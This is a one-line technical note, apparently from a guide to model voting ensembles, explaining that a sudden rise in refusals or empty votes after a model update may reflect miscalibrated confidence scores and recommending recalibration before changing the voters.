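- Refusals or empty votes rise suddenly after a model update. The new model may report lower confidence without being less accurate, in which case the designer should recalibrate its scores before changing who votes.
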